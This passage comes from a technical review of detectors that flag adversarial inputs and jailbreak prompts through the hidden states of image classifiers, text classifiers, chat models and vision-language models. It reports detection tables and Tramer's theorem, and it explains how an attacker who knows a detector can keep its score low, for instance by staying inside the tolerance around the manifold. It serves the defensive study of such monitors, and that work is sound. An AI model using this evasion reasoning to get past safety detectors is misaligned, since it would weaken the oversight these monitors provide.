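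| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 191 | 148 | 224 | 337 | 451 | 549 |
| Running sum | 191 | 181 | 180 | 212 | 253 | 298 |
| Difference between layers | 191 | 355 | 1,001 | 1,352 | 1,494 | 1,535 |
| Residual, attacked texts | 1.8 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 16.7 |

The states lie near a subspace with far fewer than 2,048 dimensions. The paper reports an average of around 350, although these six values average 317. But by layer 6, the subspace for the differences fills three quarters of the space, so it would contain about three quarters of a random perturbation's energy along the feature axis.

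The paper presents the residuals as evidence that the subspaces detect the attack and that the error grows with depth. The growth is uneven, and without the residuals of clean texts for comparison, the figures don't give a detection rate.

### Correcting OPT-1.3B

The controller's weights were chosen by trying 0 and 0.5 for each term. The running sum got a weight of 0, so the experiments used only the state and the difference. Using both improved accuracy under attack by an average of 2.35 percentage points over using the state alone, so most of the controller's benefit comes from the state.

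SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs, and the task is to determine whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the accuracy of OPT-1.3B on clean pairs and under four automatic attacks that edit words or characters. The attacks targeted the underlying classifier, so the figures presumably apply to an oblivious attacker.

| Texts | SNLI, uncorrected | SNLI, corrected | MNLI, uncorrected | MNLI, corrected |
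|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.24% | 88.69% | 86.89% | 84.27% |
| A2T | 49.15% | 63.28% | 54.47% | 65.87% |
| PSO | 48.00% | 60.06% | 45.14% | 59.08% |
| TextBugger | 17.57% | 41.79% | 24.12% | 45.97% |
| TextFooler | 16.64% | 44.70% | 21.68% | 49.13% |

On SNLI, correction raises accuracy by 12 to 28 points under attack and lowers it by 2.5 points on clean pairs. Under TextBugger and TextFooler, the corrected model is still only 8 to 12 points above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Processing 10,000 examples took 123.5 seconds without correction and 124.1 seconds with it, whereas the iterative solver from the image experiments took 757 seconds.

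The correction is fast because it uses a formula that assumes, among other things, that the subspaces for the state and the difference are perpendicular. This is impossible in layer 6, because their dimensions add up to 2,084 and the space has only 2,048. The correction still works on these tests, but the theory behind the formula does not explain why.

Keeping less variance makes the correction stronger but reduces accuracy on clean inputs. For RoBERTa-large, another language model, keeping 95% of the variance instead of 99% raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 37% to 49% but lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 87%. Keeping only 85% lowered clean accuracy to 45%.

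With RoBERTa-large, correction gained 4 to 10 points against the four automatic attacks on SNLI, but only about 1 point on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to defeat language models. One explanation is that the ANLI pairs are difficult but ordinary writing. Their hidden states would then lie close to the manifold, as with the mislabelled but realistic characters that Stutz and colleagues found, so there would be little to correct.

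### Two detectors for text classifiers

Raina and Gales also built what they call a residue detector. They expected an attack to leave traces in the middle principal components of a sentence's embedding, because the first few components carry the label and the network removes almost everything from the last ones. Their detector is a linear classifier with 769 parameters, trained on clean texts and attacked copies. It takes as input the embedding of a special token that summarizes the whole text.

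The detector reached F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.99 on five datasets, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the Mahalanobis distance. The baseline for these scores is 0.67, which is the F1 score from flagging every text in a test set that is half clean and half attacked. The detector also reached 0.81 on an attack that appends words, after training only on word replacement.

The detector's success depended on the size of the edits. On the emotion classifier, it scored 0.84 against word replacement. Against the PGD version, which makes small continuous changes, it scored 0.67, no better than flagging every input. It did nearly as badly on images perturbed with ordinary PGD.

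To find the signal, Raina and Gales kept five neighbouring components at a time and retrained the detector. The window starting at the fifth component worked best. Those components may well belong to the principal subspace of a residual detector that keeps 99% of the variance, in which case the residual would miss them.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, fitted a detector on clean texts alone. It takes the 768 features from the end of a text classifier and works in three steps:

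1. Kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of PCA, reduces the features to 100 coordinates.
2. A Gaussian distribution describes the clean coordinates of each class. To stop outliers from distorting it, the fit uses only the tightest subset of points.
3. The score of a new text is its likelihood under the Gaussian of the predicted class, and a low likelihood raises the alarm.

The detector discards the residual and measures how unusual a text is within the kept coordinates, so with ordinary PCA it would miss an off-manifold move. Kernel PCA instead computes its coordinates from the similarities exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) between the new state x and the clean states x_i. A step of length h at right angles to all the differences x − x_i multiplies every similarity by exp(−γh²), which changes the coordinates. In one comparison, on film reviews attacked with TextFooler, kernel PCA caught 96.3% of attacks and ordinary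 PCA caught 89.5%.

The table shows the share of attacks caught at a 10% false positive rate, with BERT as the classifier. IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews, and AG-News contains news items. The last column shows results for a competing detector that looks for rare words and doesn't use hidden states. It was tuned on examples of each attack.

| Texts and attack | Gaussian, all 768 features | Kernel PCA | Kernel PCA, robust fit | Rare words |
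|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 86.3% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| IMDB, BAE | 81.8% | 92.5% | 93.8% | 62.1% |
| AG-News, PWWS | 70.4% | 89.8% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| AG-News, BAE | 72.7% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 64.3% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 33.3% | 61.3% | 66.1% | 60.8% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 23.2% | 46.6% | 54.3% | 79.9% |

In every row, the Gaussian over all 768 features catches fewer attacks than either version of kernel PCA. Some of its variances are as small as 10⁻¹², so even slight estimation errors can distort the score. SST-2 is hard for all the detectors. Yoo and colleagues suggest this is because its texts are short, with a median of 16 words against 161 for IMDB. A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for most uses.

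### Chat models and safe prompts

The usual concern with chat models is jailbreaks, prompts designed to get an answer the model would normally refuse. A jailbreak need not be a small change to a harmless prompt, so there may be no clean original to subtract. Without one, there is no perturbation to split into in-manifold and off-manifold parts, and a detector can only measure how far the prompt's hidden state lies from those of ordinary prompts.

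Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested this on six chat models, with detectors fitted only on safe prompts. They argue that safe prompts don't share a single low-dimensional surface. Prompts about similar things use similar features, but those features change from one neighbourhood of prompts to the next, so one compressed representation for all of them works poorly. This resembles the argument for giving each class of images its own manifold, except that the neighbourhoods have no labels.

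They first translate hidden states into the features of a sparse autoencoder, of which about 100 out of 16,384 are typically active, and group the safe prompts into clusters. One detector keeps the most frequently active features and measures the distance to the centre of the nearest cluster. The other adapts the autoencoder to each cluster and measures the length of the residual. The table gives areas under the ROC curve for separating safe from unsafe inputs. The last column gives the results for a linear classifier trained on both safe and unsafe examples.

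| Model | Distance to centre | Residual in cluster | Mahalanobis distance | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.982 |

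The residual detects unsafe inputs fairly well in the five larger models, but the Mahalanobis distance, which uses neither clusters nor sparse features, scores within 0.005 of the residual in four of them. The local structure seems to help much less than the argument implies, except in GPT-oss.

The trained classifier performs better in every case, but it was trained on unsafe examples, and new kinds may look different from those. *Local Sparsity* also reports near-optimal results when the detector uses about 1% of unsafe data to adjust its score in each cluster. This works because unsafe prompts concentrate in a few clusters, but it means the detector is no longer fitted on clean data alone.

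*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compresses hidden states with a tensor decomposition, as the PID method does, but then trains a classifier on jailbreaks and benign prompts. *TrajGuard* (2026) is closer to methods that measure distance from clean data. It reduces hidden states to 64 principal components and measures their Mahalanobis distance to benign hidden states while the model is writing its answer. Like the detector of Yoo and colleagues, it keeps the leading components and drops the residual.

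### Images given to vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images as input, so an attacker can again make small continuous changes. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and found that the plain residual, or reconstruction error, differed negligibly between clean and attacked images.

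The detector in that paper uses the autoencoder's features instead. It compares how strongly each of 32,768 features responds to clean and attacked images, selects the 256 with the largest difference, and counts how many of them a new image activates. The threshold is set using only clean images, but choosing the features requires attacked ones. Ten attacked images gave an F1 score of about 0.8.

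Averaging the counts from three layers gave an F1 score of 0.97 when the test images resembled those used for setup. A single layer was less reliable. In one test, the features were chosen using one attack and then tested on a different one. Features from the layer that connects vision to language caught only 35% of the attacked images, while the three-layer average caught 99%.

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) compares a trained detector for CLIP with two baselines based on residuals. The detector consists of three small networks and a support vector machine, trained on pairs of clean and PGD images. It flags an image only if the networks' average score passes a threshold set on normal images and the support vector machine also classifies the image as attacked. The residual baselines use no attacked images for training. The table shows the share of successful attacks caught, with perturbations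 limited to 3/255 and thresholds set for a false positive rate of at most 0.1%.

| Detector | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 steps | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResidualMSE | 18.30% | 25.44% | 4.68% | 39.27% | 0.084% |
| ResidualDiag | 19.37% | 27.14% | 4.78% | 40.90% | 0.080% |
| VoteAlign | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.48% | 100.00% | 0.027% |

The residual's detection rates are low partly because the threshold is strict. If clean and attacked scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, catching 18.3% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.084% would correspond to an area under the ROC curve of about 0.94. Many of the image detectors in earlier sections had similar areas, and none of those was tested at such a low false positive rate. VoteAlign still performs far better, but its test attacks are mostly variants of the PGD attack it trained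 on, with the same size limit, and they target only the classifier.

### Off-manifold or merely unusual

A hidden state can lie far from clean data because an attacker has pushed it off the manifold or because the input is rare. Word-replacement attacks show evidence of both. The rare-word detector beats the hidden-state detector against PWWS, so that attack is detectable partly because it uses unusual words. Against BAE, which uses a language model to choose its replacements, the rare-word detector catches under two thirds of the attacks on IMDB and AG-News, while the hidden-state detector catches more than nine in ten.

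When Yoo and colleagues included failed attacks, meaning edited texts that the classifier still labelled correctly, their detector did much worse on the subtler attacks. A detector of odd wording should have flagged many of those texts too, so the change in the predicted class probably accounts for much of the signal.

The question is harder for chat models, and there is less evidence. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial prompts must depart from typical language to exploit a model's weaknesses. They fit a detector on about 40,000 safe prompts, using three text encoders instead of the chat model's hidden states. When set to catch 95% of the harmful texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the detector wrongly flags 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

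However, the safe texts in this test came from collections of instructions for chatbots and the harmful ones from Twitter. A detector could separate the two by style without recognizing harm, and might also flag harmless tweets. A more relevant test is OR-Bench, which checks whether a safety system rejects harmless requests. Ganguly and colleagues report 75% fewer wrongful refusals on it than with traditional methods.

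*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) instead describes jailbreaks as lying between malicious and benign behaviour. If a jailbreak's hidden state were halfway between a benign state on the clean subspace and a malicious state off it, its residual would be half as long as the malicious state's and its score a quarter as high. This would make jailbreaks harder to detect than openly harmful requests. The method therefore tracks how a prompt's nearest benign neighbours change in rank from layer to layer, much as Katzir and Elovici followed the labels of an image's neighbours.

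No one has decisively tested either account. A decisive test would need harmless prompts as unusual in form as the jailbreaks, such as odd role-play or text in a rare format. If a detector flagged these prompts as often as the jailbreaks, it would be measuring rarity.

Wan and Yang ran a similar test on images. They gave CLIP normal pictures from three new domains, first with thresholds set on ImageNet photographs and then with thresholds set on each new domain. The target false positive rate was 0.5% throughout. The table gives the results for ResidualMSE.

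| New domain | Attacks caught, ImageNet threshold | False positives, ImageNet threshold | Attacks caught, new threshold | False positives, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 47.76% | 3.15% | 9.45% | 0.15% |
| Textures | 57.00% | 6.50% | 1.00% | 0.35% |
| Satellite images | 91.09% | 33.00% | 26.73% | 0.25% |

With the ImageNet threshold, the residual flags a third of clean satellite images. Resetting the threshold removes the false alarms but also most of the detections, because attacked and clean images from the new domain have similar scores. VoteAlign caught every attack in all three domains with at most 0.25% false positives, so the attacks leave a distinctive trace in CLIP's features, but the length of the residual is a poor measure of it.

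Training on attacks doesn't guarantee this stability. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls* tested a simpler detector that compared each image's hidden states with the average clean and attacked states, also at three layers. In one test, after being set up on medical images, it wrongly flagged about 95 of 100 ordinary photographs. The detector that counts sparse features wrongly flagged about 10, still five times the target rate of 2%.

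## What remains when the attacker knows the detector

Every step in computing a residual detector's score is differentiable: the network's layers, a subtraction, a projection and a squared length. An attacker who knows the detector can therefore calculate how each pixel affects the score, as with the network's output, and search for a perturbation that produces the wrong label while keeping the residual small.

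The detector's score is a single number, so it restricts the attacker very little. To first order, keeping it constant imposes one linear condition on the change to the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the attacker still has 3,071 dimensions to work in. Monitoring five layers separately would impose only five conditions.

Even a large off-manifold change can leave the score unchanged. In the 512-unit layer from the earlier examples, a typical clean state has a residual e with a squared length of 0.48. Replacing e with −e moves the state to the opposite side of the subspace at the same distance, so the score is identical even though the change has an energy of 4 × 0.48 = 1.92. The high detection rate calculated earlier for much smaller perturbations assumed that they were unrelated to the clean residual, but an informed attacker has a reason to choose a related one. The attacker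 may not be able to produce such a change, however, because they control only the input and the new state must also get the wrong label.

Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detectors in 2017 and concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial inputs are not intrinsic to those inputs. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who did not know a detector was in use.

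### Correction under an informed attack

Chen and colleagues tested their method for correcting hidden states against an attacker who had full access to both the network and the corrector. The table shows the accuracy of three adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Network | Uncorrected | Corrected, oblivious attacker | Corrected, informed attacker |
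|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 66.61% | 48.77% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.31% | 65.49% | 49.96% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.68% | 65.17% | 48.98% |

Correction raised accuracy by 16 to 18 percentage points against an oblivious attacker, but by only 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30 points against one who knew the detector, an average of 0.33. The paper's text puts this average at 0.5 to 1 point, which is more than its own figures support. On a test set of 10,000 images, a gain of 0.05 points is five images. Correction also lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.05 to 0.33 points, so the net benefit is close to zero.

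The last two columns differ in more than the attacker's knowledge. For the informed test, Chen and colleagues retrained the embedding functions on attacked inputs, so the functions no longer described a manifold of clean states alone. They also used simple two-layer autoencoders throughout, whereas the oblivious test used a larger network for the input image. They suggest that more expressive embedding functions might do better. But the gain nearly vanished even though the retraining should have helped the defender.

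The test covers only adversarially trained networks, which have less to gain from correction. The paper reports no results for ordinarily trained networks against an attacker who knows the detector. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a stronger one might remove the remaining fraction of a point.

### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr's theorem gives a more general reason to expect difficulty than one failed test, which might only reflect a poor manifold. The theorem turns any detector robust up to distance ε into a classifier robust up to ε/2. The classifier is robust on at least as large a share of test inputs as the detector, and its error on clean inputs is no higher.

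When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches for a nearby input that the detector accepts and returns that input's label. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. If an attacker moves an input by ε, the midpoint of the move is within ε/2 of both ends. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so the detector accepts the perturbed input only if it has the same, correct label. The detector also rejects clean inputs on which the classifier is not robust, so if the classifier has 79% robust accuracy, the detector accepts 79% of clean inputs with the correct label.

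The theorem covers the whole system, from input to label or rejection, and holds for any measure of distance. It therefore applies to a residual detector even though the detector takes its measurement in a hidden layer. Tramèr notes that the results extend easily to randomized detectors.

### What the theorem implies for published claims

Several of the detectors discussed earlier fail Tramèr's comparison with the best classifier at half the perturbation size. Lee and colleagues' results for the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 imply a classifier with at least 81% accuracy at 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results on ImageNet imply at least 76% at 5/255, where the best classifier reached 30%. Both papers measured detection of fixed attacks. Their figures are implausible as estimates of the worst case, which is how Tramèr reads them, but they can still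 be true for oblivious attackers.

The main caveat is that the implied classifier needs too much computation for anyone to run. A defender of high detection claims could reply that a classifier with unlimited computing time might well be much better than today's. Tramèr answers that nobody knew how to turn extra computation into robustness. The limiting factor seemed to be data, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but this does not carry over to new ones. The construction uses the trained detector unchanged and needs no further data.

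This argument rests on experience, and it is incomplete. For some artificial problems, theorists have proved that a robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to learn. The classifier that the reduction produces takes too much computation to run, so the reduction does not show that detection is hard on those problems, and detection could in principle be easier there.

Correcting a hidden state resembles the search in the proof, since both look for a nearby point that the detector would accept and use that point's label. The corrector takes a few steps towards the manifold instead of searching exhaustively, and may reach an accepted point with the wrong label. The failed correction test is therefore what one would expect if such points are common within 8/255 of an image, but it doesn't refute any detector.

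### Attackers who do not know the detector

Many attackers will not know about the detector, and it can still be useful against them. Correction gained 16 to 18 points in the table above, and many of the detectors in earlier sections had areas under the ROC curve above 0.9. Detectors perform worse at strict thresholds, as Wan and Yang's test of the plain residual on CLIP showed.

People make the same argument for transferred attacks, which the attacker prepares on one network and uses on another. The attacker doesn't have the weights of the network under attack, which should make these attacks easier to handle in one respect. But a perturbation made on a different network may shift the hidden states in other directions, or need to be longer to work at all. Transferred attacks could therefore be detected more or less often than attacks made on the network itself, so they need a separate test.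 The oblivious tests of Chen and colleagues used attacks made for the network they protected.

How long an attacker stays unaware of the detector depends on circumstances outside it. Publishing the method or selling it widely can end the protection, even if the detection rate measured in the laboratory stays the same.

### Forcing larger perturbations

A detector might also be worth having if it forced the attacker to make bigger, more visible changes. Under Tramèr's theorem, a detector could withstand perturbations up to twice as large as those the best classifier withstands at the same accuracy.

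Certified defences provide evidence that detectors can achieve this factor of two. They come with a proof that covers every perturbation within the limit, so no attacker can invalidate their figures. Tramèr compares a certified classifier with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10. The classifier guarantees 39% accuracy at 4/255, and the detector 37% at 8/255. The classifier guarantees 33% at 8/255, and the detector 32% at 16/255. These accuracies are low, and neither defence measures distance from a manifold, but the detector nearly matches the classifier's accuracy against perturbations twice as large.

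A manifold detector accepts every hidden state within a threshold distance of the manifold, and in the 512-unit example that distance is larger than the typical clean residual. Attacks confined to an image manifold have to be several times as long as unconfined ones, but the detector doesn't confine attackers in this way. If projecting hidden states had forced attackers to use much larger perturbations, accuracy at 8/255 in Chen and colleagues' informed test should have risen clearly, but it rose by less than one point.

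### Random projections

Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, replace the single fitted subspace with several random ones. Their detector

1. computes the mean hidden state of each class from clean images;
2. draws M random matrices, each of which maps the d coordinates of a state to k;
3. finds the class mean nearest to the new state after each projection;
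4. flags the input if too few of the M projections agree on the class.

With M = 8, a clean photograph of a cat might get eight votes for "cat", while an attacked one might get four for "dog", three for "cat" and one for "frog". The most common label would then have only half the votes, so the detector would flag the image.

The method works because each projection distorts distances. The distortion rarely changes which class mean is nearest when a state is much closer to one than to the others, but it splits the votes when two means are about equally far away. Projections that preserve distances better therefore detect attacks less well. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, raising k from 16 to 128 lowered the area under the curve from 0.954 to 0.873. Using more projections helps, and the area rose from 0.764 with M = 2 to 0.970 with M = 32.

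The areas ranged from 0.915 to 0.975 across six untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and house-number images, with k = 16 and M = 8. On mini-ImageNet, a harder photograph dataset, they fell to between 0.74 and 0.87. For targeted FGSM, which tries to produce a particular wrong label, the area was only about 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The other targeted attacks gave areas of 0.86 to 0.89.

Drenkow and colleagues argue that counting votes increases robustness against many powerful attacks because the count has no useful derivative. Random matrices that the attacker can't predict might make attacks harder still. But neither feature removes the inputs that pass the detector. A state that coincides with the mean of a wrong class is nearest to that mean in every projection, so it gets a unanimous vote. States close enough to that mean will also pass nearly every time.

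The attacks in the experiments had full access to the network but took no account of the detector. Drenkow and colleagues describe the results as an approximate lower bound on detection, since an attacker with less access should do no better. That overlooks an attacker who also knows the detector. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that an attack adapted to evade the detector might be less effective at fooling the network, but they leave the question to future work. Random projections may well make the detector harder to evade for an attacker who knows about it, but the experiments don't measure how much harder.

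### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Among the best-known rivals to the Mahalanobis distance is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues introduced as a detection score in 2018. It estimates the dimension of the data around a state from the distances T_1 ≤ … ≤ T_k to its k nearest clean neighbours. The usual estimate is

[ (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j<k} log(T_k/T_j) ]⁻¹.

The estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is high when a state's neighbours are all at very similar distances from it, because in a high-dimensional space most of the points in a ball are close to its surface. Adversarial states tend to have a higher LID than clean ones.

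Pushing a hidden state off the manifold can raise both its residual and its LID estimate, though computing LID requires no fitted surface. Suppose a state on the manifold has its three nearest neighbours at distances 1, 1.5 and 2, which gives an LID estimate of 2.0. If the state moves 3 units at a right angle to the manifold, the distances become 3.16, 3.35 and 3.61 by Pythagoras' theorem. These are much closer together in proportion, so the estimate rises to 9.8.

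The original LID and Mahalanobis detectors learn to weight their layers from attacked images. Drenkow and colleagues instead fitted them on about 400 clean CIFAR-10 images. For the two ResNets, excluding plain random noise, the area under the ROC curve fell to between 0.50 and 0.57 for LID and between 0.50 and 0.60 for the Mahalanobis detector. With ten times as many clean images, the Mahalanobis detector recovered to between 0.83 and 0.90, but LID did not improve. The Mahalanobis detector's recovery makes sense, because 400 states are too few to determine a covariance matrix for 512 units. Random projections reached about 0.96 to 0.97 with the larger set.

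Tramèr's check also casts doubt on LID, whose published results on MNIST imply a classifier with at least 99% accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.1. The best actual classifier reached 72% at that distance.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) estimates the dimension of gradients instead of hidden states. For each image, it computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the last layer's weights, adds this gradient to a reference set from clean images, and re-estimates the dimension of the whole set. It flags the image if the new estimate falls outside the 10th to 90th percentiles for clean images. On CIFAR-10, it detected 92.7% of DeepFool images, 96.4% of FGSM images, 98.4% of basic iterative method images, and all PGD and Carlini-Wagner images.

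These rates come with a false positive rate of about 20%, because the detector cuts off a tenth of clean images at each end. The paper doesn't report the 20% figure. In the earlier example of 100,000 inputs with 100 attacks, the detector would raise nearly 20,000 false alarms.

A more basic problem is that the training loss depends on the correct answer, and the published algorithm takes the test image's label as an input. For the last layer, the gradient for class c is the hidden state multiplied by p_c, the probability the network gives that class, or by p_c − 1 if c is the correct class. If the network gives the correct class 99%, these multipliers are all 0.01 or less in size, but if it gives a wrong class 99%, two of them are close to 1 in size, and the gradient is about a hundred times as long. If the experiments used true labels, the score depended on whether the prediction was wrong,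 which is what it was meant to detect. A deployed detector has no true label, and anyone who had one could find the mistake by comparing it with the prediction.

Razmjoo and colleagues say they focused mainly on non-adaptive attacks. They took their baseline figures from another paper and didn't compare GradID with LID or the standard Mahalanobis detector, so their results can't show whether GradID is better than manifold distance.

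Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, stay closer to the method of Lee and colleagues. They measure the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class and use it to detect machine-written text, watermarks and false statements as well as adversarial images. Each class has its own covariance matrix, with a component common to all, instead of sharing a single matrix. A random projection first reduces the number of coordinates, here to save computation and stabilize the estimates. The last step trains a classifier on the scores of normal and abnormal examples, so the complete method needs attacked images for training.

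The framework's main addition is protection against bad fitting data. One version fits each class to the h of its n states whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which leaves out scattered outliers. A second version discards individual coordinates instead of whole states. With n = 1,000 and h = 750, the estimates are guaranteed to stay bounded if up to a quarter of the states are corrupt. This addresses the kind of failure seen in the mobile-network example, though bounded estimates can still be inaccurate. An informed attacker who alters an input after the fitting doesn't change the estimates, so the guarantee doesn't protect against this attack.

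In Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, the question is what happens to a detector when its owner replaces the network. 

Hidden states differ between networks, so a detector trained on one network's states rarely works on another's. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a detector on hidden states from four depths of a first network, using clean and PGD-attacked images. For a new network, they keep most of the detector and learn only how to translate the new hidden states into the form the retained part takes as input, using the first network's states as a guide.

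All the attacks in the final tests were informed, with perturbations limited to 8/255. They cut the new classifier's accuracy from 85% to 9%. Averaged over three image collections and three pairs of networks, the area under the curve was 0.877 for the adapted detector, 0.840 for one trained from scratch and 0.299 for the old detector without adaptation. With only 1% of the training data for the new network, the detector trained from scratch did better than the adapted one, at 0.789 against 0.764.

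These are the best informed-attacker results among the recent detectors here, but the breakdown by attack raises a doubt.

| Informed attack | Steps | Trained from scratch | Adapted detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.810 | 0.874 |
| Carlini-Wagner style | 40 | 0.835 | 0.885 |
| APGD style | 100 | 0.877 | 0.912 |

The adapted detector performs better against longer attacks, even though an attacker with more steps should evade it at least as well as one with fewer. The attacks also differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that the longer ones increased the confidence of the misclassification by sacrificing evasion, and that a worst-case attack would weaken detection further. Vashagh and Razavi-Far list stronger adaptive attacks as future work, along with other kinds of perturbation and non-convolutional networks.

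Replacing the network is less of a problem for a principal subspace than for the adapted detector. The builder needs only clean images and one matrix computation to refit the subspace, whereas the adapted detector has to run both the old and the new network on every input.

### What a convincing test must report

The most useful single figure is the accuracy of the whole system: the share of test inputs that it accepts and labels correctly when clean, and rejects or labels correctly under attack. Tramèr encourages authors to report it because it allows a direct comparison with classifiers at half the perturbation limit. If a paper gives only separate rates, the figure is at least

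1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on clean inputs).

An area under the curve gives no useful bound of this kind. At a fixed threshold, the adapted detector in *GraphRectify* was right 70.8% of the time. If half the test inputs were clean, its false positive rate and its share of missed attacks add up to 58.4%. With a clean error of 15%, the system's accuracy is then at least 26.6%, which is low enough to be achievable without a breakthrough in classification.

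An informed attack may still be too weak to test a detector properly. Tramèr discusses a detector by Raghuram and colleagues that missed at most 5% of informed attacks on MNIST, at a false positive rate of up to 20%. The attacks could move an image by an L2 distance of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could substitute a genuine image of another digit, so no detector should be robust to such attacks. A test should therefore measure how detection changes as the attack gets more steps and a larger distance limit. If detection doesn't fall, the attack needs more work before anyone draws conclusions about the detector.

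The oblivious and informed tests should use the same fitted manifold, layers and threshold, so that only the attacker's knowledge changes. They should cover both normally and adversarially trained networks, and the detector should not receive information it would lack in real use, such as the true label. The threshold should come from held-out clean inputs and give a low, stated false positive rate. If the detector has random parts, the results should cover many random draws.

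A test of a manifold detector should also separate the in-manifold and off-manifold parts of perturbations made by an attacker who knows the detector, and compare both with random noise of the same length. If the off-manifold part shrinks while the attack still succeeds, the attacker has moved onto the manifold, and a tighter threshold won't help. If the off-manifold part stays large but the detector's score doesn't rise, the attacker is exploiting the tolerance around the manifold, and a closer fit might help. The test should also report the size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds with the detector and without it, because the ratio of the two sizes measures how much harder the detector makes the attack.
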